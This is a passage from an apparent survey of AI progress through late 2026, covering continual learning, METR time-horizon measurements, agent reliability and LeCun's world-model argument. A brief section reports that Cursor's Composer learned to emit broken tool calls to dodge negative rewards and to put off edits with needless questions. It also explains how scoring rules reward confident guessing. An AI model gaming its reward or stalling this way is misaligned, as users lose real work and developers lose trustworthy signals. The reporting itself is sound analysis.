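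**Self-generated training data.** In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, a model writes its own training material and then trains on it. Given a short passage, it might write out the facts that follow from it. The researchers then asked questions about the passage without showing it. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% when the model also trained on its own notes, which it had learned to write through reinforcement learning. SEAL did not solve forgetting, and the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on new ones.

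**Separate memory modules.** Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model with 1.3 billion weights a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any token. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the slots that the fact activates far more than ordinary text does. They reported in October 2025 that learning new facts this way lowered the model's score on an unrelated set of questions by 11%, while ordinary training on the same facts lowered it by 89%. Sarmah's *Continual Learning* presents this method and Google's Nested Learning as breakthroughs, but the Meta test involved a small model and simple facts, which is a different kind of task from learning how a particular office works.

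**Sparse edits made by a model.** The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit may have unlocked ability the small model already had instead of teaching it new mathematics.

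In the second, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, a set of practice problems with graded answers, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit by running itself up to 20 times. In eight sessions of the main experiment, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by four points, and the third raised it too little to rule out luck. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

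The larger model's gains did not accumulate, because every session began with the original weights. The experiment therefore demonstrated self-editing, not continual learning. The work had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

### Does the learning have to be in the weights?

An agent can improve a good deal without any change to its model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) paired a fixed model with an external memory that turns each finished task into short written rules. In one condition the system was told only whether it had succeeded, and in another it received corrections. A control version could search a fixed set of documents but could not add to them. All versions started with about the same success rate. Over repeated trials, the control's rate stayed flat, while the learning versions' rates rose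 as the memory filled. The result held with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers work for The Memory Company, so an outside replication would be valuable.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its agent faced a stream of scenarios and could try each one only once, as in real work. Updating the agent's weights helped more with later scenarios and caused less forgetting than keeping past experience in the context window. The system stored each attempt and trained on it repeatedly to learn enough from it. But the experiments covered only one adversarial task, so the result is weak evidence of which method would work better in an office.

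*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same sequences of tasks and helps explain why the two experiments disagree. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was the most effective way to keep up with changed facts, though noisy rewards disrupted it. The paper concludes that different kinds of change require different kinds of update. For instance, a note can record a new office rule but may not capture a skill that takes months of practice.

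### Systems in use at the end of 2026

Stored memory is now an ordinary product feature. Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October with what it calls active memory. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). But Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, who study how to evaluate systems that keep learning, describe changing a model's weights after deployment as still under research.

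The best-documented case of a deployed model that trains on its own work is Composer, the programming agent of the software company Cursor. Cursor trains Composer on a reward signal derived from users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor's results for Composer 1.5 showed that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

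The training also taught the model to produce broken tool calls, which avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor could find and correct these problems because its engineers control the process. If a system updated itself separately for every customer, its developer would have far more versions to monitor.

Composer shows that periodic retraining can become frequent enough to resemble continual learning. But the retraining draws on billions of tokens from many users, so the model mostly learns what those users have in common. One customer's unusual coding rules would have little influence on the next version.

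### The dispute about context and retraining

Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning a central topic in the debate about AGI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called its absence a huge bottleneck. After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools for producing his podcast, he concluded that large companies were slow to adopt language models because getting normal human work out of the models was hard, not because managers were too conservative. Sutskever agreed with him about continual learning.

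Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares a real agent to an employee or intern (Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He expected such agents to take about a decade and named continual learning among the missing abilities. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, thinks he would have called today's models AGI had he seen them seven years ago. But The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he told his followers in 2026 that the models still could not learn from experience.

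Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to training AI systems first and deploying them later. He argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure builds on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. That algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, which is that networks tend to get worse at learning anything new after long training. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

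Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik also want a new design. Their March 2026 proposal, described in the Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, has one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. Today human engineers make most of those decisions.

Others think the substitutes may be enough. Patel sets out their case before arguing against it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a mid-2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months, the model could learn the job there without any change to its weights.

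By a rough calculation, current products are far from this. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. Normal speech, at 150 words a minute, would fill that time with 9.4 million words, or about 12 million tokens, which is 12 times GPT-6 Astra's context window. Anything the employee sees would add to the total.

Memory is also a problem. A standard language model stores a set of numbers for each token it reads, in what is called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, point out that this cache grows in proportion to the text and can exceed the size of the model itself. If a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 328 kilobytes. The cache outgrows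 the model's 140 gigabytes of weights at about 430,000 tokens, and 12 million tokens would need nearly 4 terabytes. Newer designs shrink the cache, and agents can summarise old material, so the memory requirement is an engineering problem rather than a fixed limit. But summaries leave out details, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

Patel adds that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise, whereas a growing cache just accumulates it. He also considers it wasteful that serving customers takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power but does almost nothing to improve the model. Neither point shows that a long context would fail, since a machine doesn't have to learn the way a person does, and a wasteful method can still work.

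Patel's argument about practice is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning works best when thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task in a simulator that resets each time. Programming allows this, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code. Nobody can replay a court case or an election, and the result may take months to arrive, so the learner has to learn a lot from a single attempt.

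Frequent retraining doesn't solve this problem if each lesson requires thousands of examples. A model can learn from a handful of examples in its context window, but the window has limited room. People who favor learning in context therefore need longer windows that remain reliable, and people who favor weight updates need a way to learn from far fewer examples. A method that reliably moved lessons from context into weights would satisfy both groups. SEAL is an attempt at roughly this with single passages.

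### Who has changed position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which is hard to score because the phrase is vague. Douglas could claim partial success because stored memory is in wide use and Cursor retrains a model every few hours, but no widely used model is known to keep updating its weights separately for each customer.

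Mowshowitz explains in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he was less sceptical than Patel from the start. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that techniques for updating weights may already be close to working and that AGI could arrive sooner than expected if they scale. By contrast, AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that earlier research focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

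Patel has changed his forecast the most. In 2025 he doubted that anyone would solve continual learning within the next few years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI systems will soon automate AI research. He maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

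## Reliability on long and loosely specified tasks

Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor is only partly about learning. Editing an episode takes hundreds of small decisions, and the client can rarely say in advance what would make it good. An editor therefore has to avoid or fix mistakes over many hours and work out what the client wants. Experts doubt that current agents do either dependably.

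### How small errors compound

If a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one that is 99.9% reliable per step succeeds 90% of the time. That difference in reliability would be hard to notice in a short demonstration. An agent with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. At 99% per step, the success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693.

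METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

The formula underestimates an agent's success rate when the agent can repair its mistakes, as a programmer does when an error message points out a mistyped name. If an agent with 99% reliability per step catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many mistakes would have the same effect. Mistakes are easier to catch in software because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, whereas misreading a clause in a contract triggers no such warning.

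Mistakes aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50%, but it was dependable on many of the tasks, and on many others trying again would not have helped.

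### Confident factual errors

An agent is unlikely to fix a mistake that looks like a correct result. Language models sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. In a long task, one invented figure can invalidate all the later work that depends on it.

Training can reward this behaviour. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so training on that score makes the model more likely to guess. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right, p, was above 75%, since p − 3(1 − p) is positive only above that value.

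Accuracy alone can hide how often a model makes false statements. A model that answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and 45 wrongly has higher accuracy than one that answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly and declines the other 40, but it makes more than four times as many false statements. OpenAI measured accuracy and the hallucination rate separately when it tested its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini on about 4,000 short factual questions and on a set of questions about people. Those models are too old for their results to show the hallucination rate of systems in late 2026.

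### How METR estimates a time horizon

The step formula is hard to apply to real work because nobody can say how many steps it takes to debug a program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a task's length by the time it takes a person instead.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, which limits the influence of one very slow person, though for some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it earned the score without doing the work.

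METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β log₂(h/t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the logarithm of the time because its tasks range from seconds to many hours. On this scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

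The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older set of tasks, the model's horizon was 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The curve reaches 80% success when β log₂(h/t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Since log₂(289/27) is about 3.42, β is about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about a third, and the curve gives it a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task.

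If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes would follow a different curve, P = 2^(−t/289). That curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. For a task that takes a person 16 hours, it predicts 10% success, while the logistic curve predicts 33%. Opus 4.5 thus failed more often on short tasks than compounding error alone would predict, and less often on long ones. This is most likely because factors other than length also affect a task's difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. Recovery from errors may also contribute, but the curve doesn't show how much each matters.

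In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a measure that requires only 50% success does not address reliability at all. Extrapolating the Opus 4.5 curve to stricter thresholds shortens the horizon to about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are alike.

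A 50% success rate can still be useful when results are easy to check, as with formal proofs, but someone who asks an agent to run a payroll can't discard the failures and try again.

### From 30 seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% horizons up to February 2026 in round numbers. The last two rows come from other reports.

| Release | Model | 50% time horizon |
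|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The original trend, a doubling about every seven months, is 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, on which horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. In March METR corrected a fitting error that had affected its measurements. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, or eightfold growth a year. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

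The values at the top of the table are very uncertain. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few were left to set an upper bound, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A model that could do 20-hour tasks might have scored almost the same as one that could do 100-hour tasks.

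Small samples had been a problem before. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered an important part of the original range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task that took two to four hours. Replacing two or three tasks could have changed the estimate considerably.

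Marcus adds that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level and that plenty of room remained at 80%. Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, so reliability had also improved, at least on tasks of this kind.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

In a typical benchmark task, an agent might have to repair a program so that it passes a given set of tests. An office worker might instead hear that a client dislikes the monthly report and that somebody should sort it out. The worker has to find out what the client dislikes, decide whose opinion counts, and judge when the report is good enough.

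METR acknowledges this difference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* collects the differences that METR's own researchers had listed. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake severely. An agent that can rerun its code until the tests pass has many more chances to recover from a mistake than a person emailing a client.

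METR timed people who were new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out, so a long time horizon does not mean that an agent can complete any large amount of work.

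Witkin also criticizes the human sample as small and biased towards METR's own peers. If these people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. But the doubling time would stay the same if the bias were equal for short and long tasks. The objection therefore weakens statements such as "this model can do a day's work" more than it weakens the claim that horizons have grown exponentially.

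Training creates a different problem, because reinforcement learning gives models the most practice at tasks that a program can score. METR (2026) says a gradable test would overestimate real performance unless it were more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks were used.

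### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Two companies have published data on the tasks their own staff give to agents, which are less artificial than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's first such report, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September and covers January to July. It counts some tasks as successes even if a person stepped in. More than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

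A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The human times are also estimates.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single horizon for "research" would average over very different abilities. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run and serve models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

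According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. An agent working alone rarely recovers from this kind of error.

Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Given the resemblance, the two charts probably measure success in similar ways. Naam read both companies' data as evidence against the best-known charts in AI.

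### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about nine minutes for Google's tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He calculated a lower figure from OpenAI's data, then raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

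He compares these horizons with what the benchmarks would predict. Among models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index came with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that rule to newer models predicts horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overshoots the real horizons by a factor of more than 100.

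The definitions of success explain part of the difference.

| Measure | Tasks | What counts as success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original time horizon | Self-contained, mostly software | Passing an automatic check | None during the run |
| OpenAI's September data | Work from its own researchers | Completing the task | Allowed |
| OpenAI's November data | Work from its own researchers | Completing the task | None |
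| Naam's adjusted horizon | OpenAI's November tasks | 80% completion, after correcting for bad requests and tool faults | None |

Familiarity with the work explains more of the gap. Naam notes that an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to a little over threefold. Even without that adjustment, a constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months it would delay a forecast by about 20 months without changing its direction.

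Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, benchmark progress is carrying over to real work less and less.

A rough calculation with OpenAI's published rates gives some support to both sides. If METR's curve also describes these tasks, and the two ranges have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became able to do many more long tasks, but the length of task they could do dependably hardly changed. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extend a two-point fit far beyond the measured success rates.

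The company data have another weakness as evidence of a trend. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. The success rate will understate the improvement if the researchers trust newer agents with harder or vaguer work of the same length, and overstate it if they learn to pick tasks that suit agents. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to the Russian report. Naam corrects for unclear requests and faulty tools, but those corrections don't ensure that old and new models are compared on the same tasks.

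Commentator Richard Hanania welcomed Naam's chart and used it in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from rising benchmark curves.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, had conceded part of the point before Naam's November essay. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project now also uses AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

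The AI Futures Project disagrees with Naam about the pace, however, and estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. At 80% of the predicted pace, the world would be less than four months behind the scenario after a year and a half. That gap is about one doubling, far less than a hundredfold error. The two assessments can both be roughly right only because they measure different things. Naam looks at how long a task agents can dependably finish inside a company, while the AI Futures Project compares the scenario's predictions with events more generally.

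Naam has good grounds for saying that a manager can't hand a model nine hours of ordinary work just because its benchmark horizon is nine hours, and METR says much the same. His claim about slower growth needs support from a longer record of results on tasks of constant difficulty.

### Work that needs judgement

METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the exponential trend continued for some abilities but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

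In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation. METR's employees scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an answer that a program could look up, and nothing automatically alerts a designer who misjudges what is worth measuring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

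These are only two tasks, and METR's staff may have unusually high standards for evaluations, since designing them is their job. But Hong's test at Epoch AI had a similar result with different work and judges. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for employees.

Experience with GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that models may not automatically get better at loosely specified work as they get better at hard problems. Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. It often does more than the user asked. He concludes that the model is most useful when the user can set up the work to require little judgement. His account draws on users' impressions rather than a controlled test.

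A clear goal doesn't always make long work manageable, however. In July 2026 METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same money. Above that budget, the human becomes the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Success was easy to measure because the only goal was a shorter training time.

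METR estimated that people in a speed contest spent about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, on each 1% gain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents fell behind as the budget grew, even though every attempt could be scored by timing it. The contest had already reached its 78th record, so the easy improvements were gone, and the human contributors said they spent most of their own time on ideas that didn't work.

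## Understanding and acting in the physical world

The agents in METR's speed contest could try an idea, time the result and start again. A robot can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, and it has to act while the world around it keeps moving. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found the start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), thinks language models will never be able to handle the physical world because they lack a proper model of it.

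A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, given their present state and an action it might take. This differs from knowing facts about the world. A language model can state that wet roads are slippery, but a driver entering a bend has to predict what this car will do at this speed if she brakes now. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, points out that a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast leads to a bad outcome. People can foresee the skid because they already know how objects move.

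The difference is one of degree. "Wet roads are slippery" is a rough prediction, so a model that has learned millions of such facts has at least a crude world model. LeCun and his critics disagree about whether that world model is good enough, and whether more of the same training would improve it.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun has made his case in papers and talks since 2022. In outline:

1. A generally intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions, or it can't plan or avoid dangerous mistakes in new situations.
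2. Text contains too little of the information needed to learn such predictions.
3. Learning to predict the next word, or every pixel of the next video frame, does not produce the right abstract representation of the world.
4. Therefore general intelligence requires a different architecture.

The need for prediction is hard to deny, but the predictions don't have to be about physical objects or come from a special component. In ARC-AGI-3, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. That program was part of a world model for one very small world.

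Robots can also do a lot without explicitly predicting what will happen. Most of the robot-control systems discussed in recent research are vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, compare 22 of the main ones and find that only two predict future observations. The others turn camera images and an instruction into a short series of movements, though they may make some predictions implicitly.

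### How much can a model learn from text?

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument, made at a Paris conference in July 2026, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A rough calculation makes this plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes, nearly three times the 40 terabytes in ten trillion tokens of text.

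Counting bytes is misleading, however. One second of video from a kitchen looks much like the next, while people write things down partly because they are worth knowing. Children born blind receive almost none of those terabytes and can still grow up with normal intelligence, so the volume of visual data can't be essential. But they do move, touch and hear, so their development doesn't show whether text alone would be enough.

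Robot experiments give more direct evidence. The company Physical Intelligence left out parts of the training data for its model π0.5 to see what each part contributed. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and environments was important for performance in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. A robot can learn what a colander is from pictures and captions, but they apparently add little to its ability to handle one. π0.5 started from a model that had already trained on a great deal of web data, so the experiment doesn't show that such data is useless.

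Models trained largely on language and images have physical knowledge that robots can use. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain* describes a model that reads pressure gauges by zooming in on the dial, calculating proportions with code and using general knowledge to interpret the result. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot reportedly uses the model for inspections. Google has also introduced two general models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, that control robot arms by planning a task and writing the control program. Kadam and Parsa leave out the results because Google has not published the methods.

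The premise about text is therefore strongest for touch, force and timing, which people rarely put into words, and much weaker for knowing what objects are for and what order to do things in. It also applies less and less to the leading models, which no longer learn from text alone.

### Prediction in an abstract space

If a camera films a car passing a tree, a system that has to predict every pixel of the next frame must predict the position of each leaf, which is practically impossible and useless to a driver. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, built the best-known version, *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

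They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program cuts each clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called representations. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip. A third network, the predictor, then guesses the second encoder's numbers for the hidden blocks, and training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error. Training doesn't reward the system for reproducing the picture, so the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the path of the car.

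If the encoders learned to give every clip the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the second encoder's weights are set to a slow running average of the first encoder's weights rather than adjusted directly by training.

Watching videos doesn't teach the system what its own actions do, so the researchers added a second stage. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the representation of the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The videos weren't labeled with the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

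To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. If z is the representation of the current camera image, s the arm's position and z_goal the representation of the photograph, the system looks for the action a that minimises

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where P is the predictor and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. With representations of just two numbers, the goal might be (3, 1). If the predictor expects one movement to lead to (2, 1) and another to (0, 2), their distances from the goal are 1 and 4, so the first movement is better. The system samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

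### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system, without further training, in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories, and with Cosmos, a video-generation model. They had trained both models further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each success rate for a single laboratory comes from ten trials.

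| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15% | 75% | | |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70% | 75% | | |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

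After training on 62 hours of robot video, a robot succeeded in 80% of its attempts to place cups in an unfamiliar laboratory. This is impressive, but the robot needed a lot of help. For picking and placing, people gave it three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The researchers also tried camera positions by hand until one worked. Placing one cup took about five minutes, with 18 movements and 16 seconds of planning for each.

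Longer tasks are harder because prediction errors build up when the predictor works from its own earlier predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed dealing with this by planning at several levels, with coarse predictions over long periods and detailed ones over short periods, but the V-JEPA 2 robot did not plan that way.

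### Do pixels get in the way?

Speed explains part of Cosmos's poor results, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that generating video is the wrong way to learn about the world. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan one movement even with a tenth as many candidates, so it searched far less thoroughly. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed one of its competitors, and they said nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot.

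A newer system has since made video prediction look like a much better approach. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* introduced DreamZero in February 2026. DreamZero starts from a video generator and predicts future video and robot movements together, choosing movements about seven times a second. After each series of movements, it replaces its predicted frames with what the camera shows, so errors don't accumulate. Its developers trained it on about 500 hours of varied robot data. According to Kadam and Parsa, the developers report that it made more than twice the average task progress of the best vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar environments.

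LeCun's strong claim, that video generators learn the wrong representation, is therefore doubtful. The weaker claim that predicting abstract representations takes less compute has better support. LeWAM, another system from 2026, replaces the video generator with JEPA representations and reaches 92.3% on a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots with 0.4 billion trainable weights, compared with DreamZero's 14 billion.

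It is also unclear how different the architecture has to be. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It differs from those models in its training target and its search for actions. Developers can add either to an existing model, and some already add future prediction to vision-language-action models. Even if LeCun is right about what is missing, the companies he criticises could adopt it without starting again.

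### Robots at the end of 2026

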